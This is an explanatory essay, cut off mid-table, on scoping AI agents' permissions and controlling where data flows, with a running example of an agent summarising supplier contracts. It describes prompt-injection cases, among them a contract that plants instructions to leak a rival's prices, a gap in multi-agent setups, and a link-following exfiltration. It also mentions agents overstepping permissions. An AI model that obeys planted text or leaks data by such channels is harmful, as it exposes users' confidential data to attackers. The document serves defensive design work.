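1. Maya's software opens a file picker that the agent can't operate.
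2. She selects the three contracts.
3. The software adds "read only" and "until tonight", then passes the list to whatever enforces it, such as the drive or a sandbox.

The agent can then access only those three files, as with Google's file picker, and no software has to interpret what Maya meant. But the picker has to stay out of the agent's control, because an agent that operates Maya's browser could otherwise select the payroll file.

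This is the most reliable method for a task like Maya's, but it needs a person who knows which files the task requires and has time to select them. It doesn't suit a company that runs 500 agent tasks a day, or a folder of scans with names like "scan_0412.pdf".

### Fixed rules for each operation

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a framework that translates each operation into the permissions it requires. An application's developers supply a tree of its data, such as folders and files, and a list of actions, such as "read" and "write". They also supply a permission function, which is ordinary code that takes a tool call with its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. When the model calls for a contract, the following happens:

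1. AC4A intercepts the call to read "/contracts/alder.pdf".
2. The permission function returns "read" on `Directory(contracts)::File(alder.pdf)`.
3. AC4A subtracts everything that Maya has already granted for reading.
4. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A refuses it and displays the missing permission.

If Maya has granted access to only the three contracts, a call for the payroll file fails because it needs a permission she hasn't granted. She could also grant `Directory(contracts)::File(?)`, where the question mark stands for any file. But if that folder holds 60 files, the agent can read all 60.

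The rules determine what each call requires but not what the whole task requires, so Maya still has to choose the grant. They do give her a check that compares the files each call requires with the files she granted, whereas an ordinary scope specifies only "read".

The check is only as accurate as the permission function. If a call reads calendar events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, the function could require permission for exactly those 46 days, or round up to two whole months and make the user grant 59. Rounding down to January is worse, because the agent could then read half of February without permission, and AC4A has no independent way to detect this.

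Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the framework on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. These case studies show how the checks work but don't measure how often developers would get a permission function wrong.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's plan, the list of calls it proposes to make. MiniScope looks up which of a service's existing scopes permit each call, finds the narrowest combination that covers them all, and asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. It then acts as a credential broker and forwards only the permitted calls.

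Let *x*<sub>*v*</sub> be 1 if the agent gets scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(*v*) be the number of operations that *v* permits. MiniScope minimises

Σ<sub>*v*</sub> cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>*v*</sub>

on the condition that for every call *e* in the plan,

Σ<sub>*v* permits *e*</sub> *x*<sub>*v*</sub> ≥ 1.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the narrowest overall grant. Suppose one call needs either scope A, which permits 5 operations, or scope C, which permits 7. Another call needs either scope B, which permits 6, or scope C. The narrowest choices are A and B, whose counts add up to 11, but C alone covers both calls and permits only 7. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized in more than one way.

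Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They also gave language models the same tables of scopes and asked them to choose the least permission each request needed. Three proprietary models from 2025 matched the solver on 70% to 83% of requests, and two open models on 20% to 34%. Newer models would probably do better, but ordinary software does this calculation exactly, so there is little reason to use a model for it. On plans spanning several applications, an agent took 4.9 seconds without protection, 5.2 with MiniScope and 20.5 with a model choosing the scopes.

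The solver also found six excessive sets of permissions in the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that permit 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the connector offered only to read it.

MiniScope's main limit is that it measures a scope by the operations it permits, not the files it covers. In Maya's task, the agent's plan contains three calls to the drive's read operation, so MiniScope finds the smallest scope that permits that operation. A call for the payroll file uses the same operation with a different file number, so if the scope covers the whole drive, MiniScope forwards the call. Zhu and colleagues state that they don't defend against attacks that stay within a granted scope. They suggest limiting the calls' arguments too, but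 only as an option, because more detailed permission requests could cause approval fatigue.

Counting operations also treats all of them as equally harmful. In Xu's BigQuery example, counting operations selects the scope that has fewer operations but permits more changes. Xu also points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

### A model infers the scope from the request

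Maya could also just describe the task and let a model work out the permissions. Three recent designs do this before the agent starts, but they differ in how closely the grant can match her description.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) uses similarity search to choose which privileges to grant for a request. A company's identity server stores an embedding of the description of every privilege, such as access to a tool that searches project information. When a user submits a request, the server embeds it and selects up to *k* of the user's most similar privileges, stopping early if the similarity drops sharply. The server writes these privileges into a macaroon, a credential that later agents can narrow but not expand.

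A larger *k* means fewer failed tasks but more excess access. On a test collection with 1,217 privileges, no request needed more than three, but with *k* = 3 the server found everything needed for only 67.7% of requests. With *k* = 10 it did so for 90.9%, but about three-quarters of the privileges it granted were unnecessary. With *k* = 60 it did so for 96.9%, and 95.4% of the privileges granted were unnecessary. Veski and colleagues emphasise that CAPMAS grants 99.5% fewer unnecessary privileges than a system that passes on everything the user has, which is a large improvement, but on a very poor alternative.

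For Maya's request, the server might select "read files", "send mail" and several other privileges. If the company lists a single read privilege for the whole drive, the agent can read the payroll file. However, CAPMAS puts Maya's original request in the token, and a model compares that request with the final action before a service carries it out. This check might catch the payroll request, but Veski and colleagues describe it as a heuristic.

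**Task-based scoping.** Noyan evaluated a design in which each permission must pass three checks. First, the department's role limits which permissions are available. Second, a classifier (RoBERTa-large, 355 million parameters) predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs, with a higher confidence threshold for riskier ones. Third, fixed rules remove dangerous pairs, such as reading a database and making web requests, unless company policy allows that department to combine them.

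The classifier was trained on 500 synthetic task descriptions and tested on 100 new ones, from a dataset introduced in Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*. It withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted at least one unneeded permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, withheld needed permissions in fewer tasks (11%) but granted unneeded ones in more (42%). Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system must withhold needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

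In Noyan's main result, the role ceiling removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions from an agent that started with all 15, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The gap is good evidence that roles are much broader than tasks. But the measure also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a classifier that granted nothing would score 100%.

Maya's agent would probably get permission to read files and lose its permissions for databases and outside email. But the 15 permissions are too coarse to allow access to a contract and not the payroll file. Noyan reaches a similar conclusion about databases, where one permission covers both harmless and sensitive records, and recommends finer permissions over a better classifier.

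**PAuth.** The design in *Beyond OAuth* is the only one of the three that limits the arguments of each call. It works like this:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so that the agent can't alter it.
2. Each service involved receives the text and has its own model translate it into a short program in a restricted language.
3. Ordinary software extracts from that program the calls the service should expect, including how to compute each argument.
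4. When a call arrives, the service compares it with the expected ones. Values from other services come with those services' signatures, so the agent can't invent them.
5. If the call doesn't match, the service asks the user.

For example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Citi signs a statement that the balance is $1,200. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi, but asks the user before paying Citi $301 or paying $300 to anyone else.

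If Maya names the three contracts in her text, the drive allows those three reads but needs her approval before it returns the payroll file. The mail service can check that the summary goes to her. But it can't predict the summary's contents, and PAuth treats model-generated text as matching no actual value, so the service would need her approval for that message as well. This also reveals her task to both services.

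The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 forbidden calls, which they created by changing amounts or recipients, substituting tools or skipping conditions. None of the forbidden calls went through without a question to the user. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks ran without any question. The other 29 left something unspecified, such as the time of a restaurant booking, and ran without questions once the researchers had reworded them.

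| Design | Test | Legitimate work affected | Excess access or attacks | Added delay or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | Ten applications, and a simulated three months of Gmail use | 18–60% of Gmail requests need confirmation | Smallest set for the plan, but no attack rate | 1–6% more time |
| CAPMAS, *k* = 10 | 1,217 privileges | 9.1% of requests lack a privilege | 75.6% of granted privileges unneeded | About 17 milliseconds |
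| Noyan's classifier | 100 task descriptions | 21% of tasks lack a permission | 23% of tasks get an unneeded one | Not measured |
| PAuth | 100 tasks, 634 forbidden calls | 29 tasks interrupted before rewriting, none after | No forbidden call passed without a question | $0.002–$0.038 per task for each service |

The rows use different tasks and units, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Only PAuth has a result for forbidden calls, and there "blocked" means the user is asked whether to approve the call. If Maya approves the payroll request in a hurry, the drive returns the file.

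### When the agent has to look first

Suppose Maya remembers only that the three contracts are somewhere in a folder of 60 files. Neither she nor a model that reads her request can specify which files they are. The agent has to look through the folder, but letting it read everything would expose 57 files it doesn't need.

Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization, in which the agent first gets permission for limited exploration and then makes a separate request for anything more. They observe that choosing a plan may require less access than carrying it out. In Maya's case, the stages could be:

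1. Maya lets the agent list the names of the files in the folder, but not open them.
2. The agent proposes three files and gives a reason for each.
3. Maya checks the proposal and grants permission to read those three.
4. The permission to list the folder ends, and the agent opens the contracts.

The agent can read at most three files at any point, and Maya checks three names instead of searching through 60. The supplier's planted text reaches the model only in the last stage, after she has settled the list. If the agent then requests the payroll file, she can see that it is a fourth file and comes from another folder.

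This requires a service that treats listing and reading as different actions. In Sharma and Grossman's example of a file system, "read" covers both, so permission to see file names would also let an agent open the files. AC4A lets developers define a separate "list" action, but they have to recognize the need for one.

File names are also data. An agent that sees "Luis_dismissal_draft.pdf" in a listing can infer that someone may be planning to dismiss Luis, even if it never opens the file. If the names are uninformative, the agent needs another step between listing the files and reading them. A trusted program could open the scans and report only which ones are supplier contracts. That program would have access to all 60 files, but the agent would get only a yes-or-no answer for each.

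PAuth handles vague requests in a similar order. The agent may look up the missing details before submitting the task, then rewrite the task's text with those details highlighted. If Maya asks for "the supplier contracts", she would get back a version that names three files, and sign it if the names are right. The agent still needs permission for the lookup.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish evidence that resolves a choice within a grant from authority to expand the grant. In their example, an agent may send a report to an approved partner contact, and it may rely on a trusted directory that identifies the contact as Alice. If a document instructs the agent to copy in Bob, doing so would expand the grant, however relevant the document looks. By the same reasoning, the agent can use a file name to help find the contracts that Maya meant, but nothing written inside a contract can add the payroll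 file to the grant.

Maya can also authorise some adaptation beforehand. She might permit the three contracts plus one more file from the same folder, so that the agent needn't interrupt her if a contract refers to a price schedule. The agent could then choose the fourth file from the other 57, and a planted instruction could influence that choice, but at most one extra file would be at risk and it couldn't be payroll.

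### Least privilege depends on the plan

The smallest permission that an agent's plan needs can still be far more than the task needs. Suppose the agent plans to search the full text of the drive for each supplier's name and then summarise what it finds. This plan needs read access to all 4,000 files. An optimiser that starts from it would correctly find that no smaller permission is enough for that plan, even though another plan needs only three files.

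Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. Let Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) be the plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*, *A*(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and *G* the permissions in the current grant. The agent should look for

π ∈ Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

If several plans qualify, the agent can compare how much data they expose, how much they cost and how much effort they require from the user. If none qualifies, it can ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or ask what the user wants.

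For Maya, *g* is the summary and *G* is read access to three contracts. Opening the three files satisfies the condition, but searching the whole drive or sending the contracts to an outside analysis service doesn't, because her grant allows neither. The agent should discard those two plans before anyone calculates their permissions.

Whether an adequate plan fits *G* depends largely on the quality threshold *q*. If a contract's prices are in a separate schedule, a summary of the three files won't include them. Whether that is good enough depends on why Maya wants the summary. If she needs the prices, no adequate plan fits *G*, and the agent should ask for the schedule. An agent that sets *q* for itself could justify almost any extra access as an improvement in quality, so the person who gave the grant should make the final decision about what counts as adequate.

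Less intrusive plans often exist. They did for most of the tasks in Cao and colleagues' study, though the researchers had built a permitted route into every task. But sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive. For example, one plan might read a sensitive file locally, while another sends a less sensitive file to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the user both plans and what each would expose. They also note that a test with a fixed plan measures only how well the permissions match that plan. This limit applies to Zhu and colleagues' comparison of MiniScope with language models. Noyan's test has a related limit. It defines one correct set of permissions for each task, so it can't reward a system for finding a way to do the task with fewer.

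### Can an attacker mislead the model that sets the permissions?

A planted instruction could mislead a model that sets permissions, just as it can mislead an agent, and the attacker would then get a valid grant instead of a refused request. Noyan acknowledges this, writing that the classifier will "faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description".

This could happen in AC4A's optional "YOLO" mode. When AC4A refuses a call in this mode, a model infers the missing permission and the system grants it without asking anyone. If the supplier's text makes the agent request the payroll file, the model can infer from the refused request which permission to add. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log.

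The usual response is to restrict what the permission-setting model reads. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that makes a predicted set of permissions the limit for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Sub-agents can get permissions only from within that limit. Under the same approach, an instruction planted in a contract would arrive too late to affect Maya's grant.

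This works only if the trusted text contains none of the attacker's words. Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste untrusted material into their own requests. If Maya copies the supplier's email into hers, the supplier has written part of the task description. A dishonest service could also hide an instruction in the description of one of its tools. *Beyond OAuth* argues that nobody can inject instructions into a service's model because it has no access to outside data, but that model also reads the tool descriptions from all the other connected services.

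Restricting the input also makes the model less useful. Without seeing the folder, it can't know that "alder.pdf" is one of the contracts, so it has to grant the whole folder or postpone the choice. With staging, a model without access to the files sets the outer limit, and someone who has seen the file names chooses which files to grant within it.

The other reply is to limit the damage with a ceiling that no model can change. If *M* is the set of permissions the model proposes and *C* is the ceiling, the agent gets

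*G* = *M* ∩ *C*.

*G* can't extend beyond *C*, however badly the model errs. The protection therefore depends on how narrow *C* is. If *C* is everything in Maya's account, a misled model can still grant all 4,000 files. In Noyan's test, the role ceiling alone left 72.1% of the risk-weighted access in place, so an attacker who completely misled the classifier would still gain a lot. The prohibitions reduced the ceilings of three of the six departments by a further 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions in the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests enforcing the prohibitions during the task instead, when an agent that has used one permission tries to use the other.

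Limiting the number of permissions gives weaker protection. CAPMAS never grants more than *k* privileges, but an attacker who can influence the request may also influence which privileges it grants, and a single privilege to read the drive is enough to expose payroll.

PAuth relies on services asking the user about anything they don't expect. If its model mistranslates the task, the user will probably just get an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule would permit a harmful call only if it happened to contain the attacker's account number or amount. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but it hardly applies to deliberate ones, since an attacker who can influence the translation would supply those details.

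These tests don't show how well the two replies work in practice. Noyan used only legitimate task descriptions, Veski and colleagues didn't attack their search, and PAuth's 634 forbidden calls tested the comparison of calls, not the translation. Until the permission-setting step has been tested under direct attack, the ceiling deserves more trust than the model. Maya's company can exclude payroll from every supplier task with one fixed rule, without predicting which contracts anyone will need, so a model that proposes the wrong files could expose a contract but not salary data.

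## Data that leaks after it was read with permission

Suppose Maya's grant fits her task exactly. The agent may read the three supplier contracts, and this time it may also email each supplier about gaps in that supplier's own contract. Alder, one of the suppliers, has planted an instruction in its contract for any AI system that writes to Alder to include the other bidders' prices. The agent reads the contracts, notices that Alder's has no delivery date, and emails Alder to ask for one, including the prices from Birch, another supplier, in the message.

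The key, the token and the sandbox all worked as intended. The agent's keys could decrypt only the three contracts. Its tokens allowed it to read those files and email those suppliers. The sandbox allowed traffic only to the drive and the mail service, and the message went through the mail service. A narrower grant wouldn't have helped, because the task required both reading Birch's contract and emailing Alder.

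All three are forms of access control, which limits which files the agent may read and which services it may use. Information-flow control limits where data may go after a permitted read, and applies the same limits to anything made from that data. Here the agent may read Birch's prices and may write to Alder, but it may not send Birch's prices to Alder. To enforce that rule, a monitor has to track where the contents of the email came from.

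### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority to do something for a party that has no right to it. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, took the idea from an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The billing records were also in that directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

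The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was for users to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user with no right to change the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

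Maya's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Alder can't read Birch's contract, but the agent can, so Alder only has to write instructions that the agent will follow. Capabilities would stop Alder from using the agent to get the payroll file, because the agent has no capability for that file. They wouldn't stop the price leak, because Maya deliberately gave the agent one capability to read Birch's contract and another to email Alder, and neither limits what the agent can copy from the contract into an email.

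Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checking two records whenever an agent uses a tool, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where the content came from. In this case, the first would confirm that Maya let the agent write to Alder, and the second would show that the message draws on Birch's contract.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction that makes the agent collect the data and send it. Maya's agent has all three, and the contracts alone account for the first two because they are confidential and written by outsiders.

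Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three. The outward channel is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. Planted text can still distort ChatGPT's answer, but ChatGPT has fewer ways to send data to an attacker. Maya could similarly have the agent draft its questions, then send them herself.

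Newer models follow planted instructions less often, but protection against leaks still seems necessary. Willison discusses a test commissioned by Anthropic in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in Claude Code's auto mode, but he wants more independent confirmation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks in which all 13 leading models tested followed planted instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

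The two results are closer than they look. None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but a true success rate of about 0.4% could plausibly produce that result even if the attempts were independent. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they provide less evidence than 720 unrelated attacks would. A supplier that sends the same contract to thousands of companies could profit from even a very low success rate.

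An objection to Willison's account is that data can leak without any hostile text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy. An agent writing three similar emails could paste Birch's prices into Alder's email by mistake. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under injection, which also supports the objection.

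Willison's combination describes when an outsider can deliberately steal data. An accidental leak requires only private data and a way to send it out. Removing either therefore addresses both kinds of leak, while removing the untrusted text still leaves the risk of accidental leaks.

### Withholding data from the conversation

An agent can't reveal data that it never received. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to agents that talk to outsiders on a user's behalf. It addresses the risk that an outsider will invent a situation in which sharing data seems reasonable. In the paper's example, an agent is booking a restaurant table when the other party announces an alien invasion and demands the user's age to save the Earth.

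AirGapAgent uses two models:

1. The user describes the task.
2. The first model, the minimiser, sees the task and the user's data but nothing from the outsider. It selects the data that the task needs.
3. The second model talks to the outsider and has only the selected data.
4. If the outsider asks for anything more, the system can refer the request to the user.

If *t* is the task and *U* is all the user's data, the second model receives

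*U*<sub>min</sub> = *M*(*t*, *U*),

where *M* is the minimiser. The outsider's question doesn't appear in the formula, so it can't influence the selection.

The researchers tested this with 20 fictional people, 26 facts about each and eight tasks, such as answering questions from a doctor's office before an appointment. On the clearer cases, with Google's Gemini Ultra model, attacks that used invented situations reduced the share of private facts that an ordinary agent protected from 94% to 45%. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attacks. However, it supplied only 87% of the facts the task needed, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent.

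Gemini Ultra also labelled which facts were private, which favours that model, although AirGapAgent helped the other three models too. The minimiser needs a precise task. When it received only a general area, such as recommendations, average protection fell from 97% to 69%, even without an attack.

Maya could apply the same idea by splitting the work. One agent would read all three contracts and report only to her. Another would see only Alder's contract and write to Alder, so it couldn't reveal Birch's prices. This is probably the best solution for her questions about missing dates. It works less well if a message depends on comparing the contracts, such as a request that Alder match the lowest price.

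### Planning before reading: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, lets an agent process untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. A planning model sees Maya's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the contracts. It writes the whole plan as a short program, which might look like this:

```python
contract = read_file("/contracts/alder.pdf")
question = ask_reader("Ask about any missing terms", contract)
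send_email("sales@alder.example", question)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan. The function `ask_reader` calls a second model, which reads the contract but has no tools. Alder's planted text reaches only this second model. The text can change the wording of `question`, but it can't change the recipient or add a step that opens another file.

In this plan, `question` can't contain Birch's prices because the second model sees only Alder's contract. If the plan instead gave that model all three contracts and had it write a question for each supplier, the planted text could make it put Birch's prices in Alder's question. The prices would then leak even though the program ran exactly as planned.

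CaMeL has a second protection for this case. Its interpreter records the sources of every value and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or blocks the call. A policy on `send_email` could block any email to Alder that contains anything derived from Birch's contract.

The two protections need separate tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any such policies, because the results would have depended on which ones they chose. Their low attack rates, discussed below, therefore show how well CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions, but not whether it would have stopped Birch's prices from reaching Alder in a planned email.

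### Working out a label

Fides, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels everything the agent handles with who may read it and whether it is trusted. When the agent makes something new from several inputs, Fides applies AgentCrypt's intersection rule, so only people who may read every input may read the result. The result is untrusted if any input is.

For the three contracts, the reader labels could be:

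- *S*(alder) = {Maya, Luis, Alder}
- *S*(birch) = {Maya, Luis, Birch}
- *S*(cedar) = {Maya, Luis, Cedar}

A text made from all three has the label

*S*(alder) ∩ *S*(birch) ∩ *S*(cedar) = {Maya, Luis}.

The agent may send a text with label *S* to a set of recipients *C* only if *C* ⊆ *S*.

| Text | Recipient | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of all three contracts | Maya | {Maya, Luis} | Allowed |
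| Email drafted from all three | Alder | {Maya, Luis} | Refused |
| Email drafted from Alder's contract | Alder | {Maya, Luis, Alder} | Allowed |

The email drafted from all three contracts stays inside the company regardless of the instructions in the planted text. Because the monitor doesn't search the email for prices, nobody can get past it by rewording or disguising them, but it would also block an email that asked only for a delivery date if the agent had drafted it from all three contracts.

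Luis could also read the summary, as in AgentCrypt. Maya could exclude him by giving the task its own label, {Maya, Alder, Birch, Cedar}. Intersecting that with {Maya, Luis} leaves only Maya.

A second rule in Fides permits an important action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. Under this rule, an ordinary agent could not send any email after reading a contract, because the whole conversation would then count as untrusted. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, and it can call a separate model, which has no tools, to process the contents. A policy can then require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message body.

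Fides can plan as it goes, whereas CaMeL needs the whole plan in advance. If the next step depends on hidden text, the planning model can request a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. For example, it can find out whether an email contains a meeting request without reading the email, and the yes or no it receives is too short to contain a planted instruction.

### What the protection costs

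Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. Against an unprotected agent, 152 attacks succeeded, and none did with the policies on. But Fides completed only about 52% of the ordinary tasks, compared with about 82% for the unprotected agent. An ordinary agent under the same policies, without Fides's variables, would have completed about 41%. With the newer o1 model, which used the variables better, Fides's completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same policies.

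Some of the lost tasks conflict with the rule itself. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as updating the user's details. Fides blocks the update because an untrusted file determined it.

CaMeL's results depend heavily on the model that writes the plan. In figures collected by *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL completed 1.4% of AgentDojo's travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with o4-mini. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks.

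Writing a plan in advance is difficult because the model must specify how to handle results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

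Better models may not be enough for tasks whose steps become clear only during the work. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), CaMeL completed no tasks for three agents that handled code repositories, shopping and everyday errands, because its planner couldn't plan the whole flow of data in advance. Maya's task is easier to plan, since she has already named the files and the recipients.

### The 2026 successors

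CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues propose, checks CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every path the program could take, then tests each path against rules such as "never message an untrusted recipient". If Maya asks the agent to write to the contact named in each contract, the plan would take the address from the contract, so Alder could choose where the message goes. CaMeLoT can reject that plan, show the planning model which path broke the rule, and have it try again. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

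*CapLite* (2026) describes a defence designed for small models. It used an average of 17,100 tokens per run, compared with 93,700 for CaMeL and 28,000 for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks on it succeeded, while 20 of 13,935 succeeded against CaMeL. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, but judging by the paper's published figures, this was under 30% of tasks during attacks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap that appears when CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a coordinating agent requested information about job applicants from a database agent, then directed a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The instruction reached neither the coordinating agent's planner nor the database agent's. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole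 request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner has no access to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the individual CaMeL agents used this gap.

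### When the labels are wrong

A wrong label does the same harm here as a wrong tag in AgentCrypt. If Birch's contract has a sharing link that anyone can open, and the software infers the contract's label from that link, the monitor would let the agent send Birch's prices to Alder.

Labels guessed from context can also be too strict. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, but point out that someone may have shared it more widely. The agent would then refuse to send the email's contents to people who already have them.

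AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them, marking a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear test of whether Fides enforces its labels, but the labels covered every place where an attack would appear. A company doesn't know those places in advance. It could mark everything from outside as untrusted, which would block more work, or use a model to decide what is safe, which would make the guarantee depend on that model.

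### A yes or no can carry a secret

Suppose Maya tells the agent to ask Alder for a discount if Birch is cheaper. The email contains a standard request, with nothing copied from Birch's contract. But if Alder knows about the rule, receiving the email reveals that Birch is cheaper. Fides labels yes-or-no answers as such, and a policy may let them influence an action even if it would block free text from doing so. Such a policy would allow this email.

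The formal guarantee behind Fides, explicit secrecy, doesn't cover this kind of leak, where an outsider learns something from which actions the agent chose. It compares two versions of Maya's data that differ only in their secrets, and requires that an outsider see the same effects if the agent takes the same series of actions on both.

A stricter property, noninterference, requires that changing the secrets changes nothing an outsider can observe. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for practical use because it would essentially prevent an agent from doing anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret. Zhou and Zhang describe a 2026 design, LLMbda, with machine-checked proofs of noninterference within its formal model.

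Small leaks add up, because *k* yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2<sup>*k*</sup> possibilities. Ten answers are enough to find a whole-number price between 0 and 1,023. In July 2026 the security researcher Ayush Paul showed a similar leak in Claude's chat product. According to Willison, Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Paul made a website with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's details by following the links. He could then read the user's name, home city and employer from the site's records.

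Each choice among 26 links can convey log<sub>2</sub> 26, or about 4.7 bits. Every address the tool opened was permitted, but the order in which it opened them revealed the secret. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched. For Maya's agent, it would help to limit how many yes-or-no answers can affect outgoing messages, but if the secret is whether Birch is cheaper, one answer is enough to leak it.

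### Who may release the data

Maya may want Alder to know that she has a lower offer. The labels would block a message telling Alder this, so someone has to authorise an exception, which security researchers call declassification. Without exceptions, labels become more restrictive as the agent combines more sources, until hardly anyone is allowed to read the results.

One approach is to treat a disclosure as intentional if only trusted instructions led to it. Telling Alder about a lower offer is Maya's decision if she writes "tell Alder we have a lower offer", but not if the agent reads those words in Alder's contract. This test establishes what Maya wants, but not whether she has the right to release the information. Her company may have promised Birch to keep its prices confidential. If so, the disclosure needs approval from someone who can waive that promise, perhaps Birch itself.

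A system that limits the form of an answer must still check that the answer came from someone with the authority to give it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". That one-bit answer determines whether a confidential document leaves the company. An agent that summarises an approval or passes it on must also preserve its limits. For example, permission to send a report to one person shouldn't be recorded simply as "approved".

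A person who approves nearly every prompt provides little protection here either. The request should show the exact text and the recipient, and the system should ask only when the labels block something the task needs. Better planning can reduce the number of requests, for example by having the agent draft Alder's question from Alder's contract alone. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of agents affects the number of tasks lost and concluded that better design can recover only part of the loss. It leaves effective release mechanisms to future work.

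### Copies that outlive the grant

Maya's grant ends tonight, so the drive will refuse the agent's requests tomorrow. But the text of the contracts may still be in the agent's conversation history, saved notes or long-term memory. If she asks the same agent next week to write to Alder about an invoice, it may still have Birch's prices. The personal details in Paul's demonstration came from this kind of store, Claude's memories of earlier conversations.

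Zhou and Zhang point out that what revocation can achieve depends on how far the data has gone. Revocation can prevent the agent from reading a contract again, but it can't recall an email that Alder has received, and it can cancel one that the mail service has already accepted only if that service cooperates. The agent's own system has to delete the copies it stores or control their later use.

Labels help if they stay with the copies. A saved note containing Birch's prices could keep the label {Maya, Luis} and the date the grant ended, and a monitor could check both before the agent used the note. GAAP, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks because checking each task alone would miss what earlier tasks had revealed. But labels work only inside software that reads them, so the label is lost if Maya pastes the summary into an ordinary document.

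For a short task, deletion is simpler. Maya's software can run the agent without long-term memory and delete its conversation history and working files once she has the summary. The summary remains, and so does any copy that the model's provider keeps under its own retention rules.

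## The three mechanisms compared and combined

Encryption, scoped credentials and sandboxes each enforce different parts of a grant. The first five rows of this table list the five parts of Maya's grant.

| | Encryption | Scoped credentials | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
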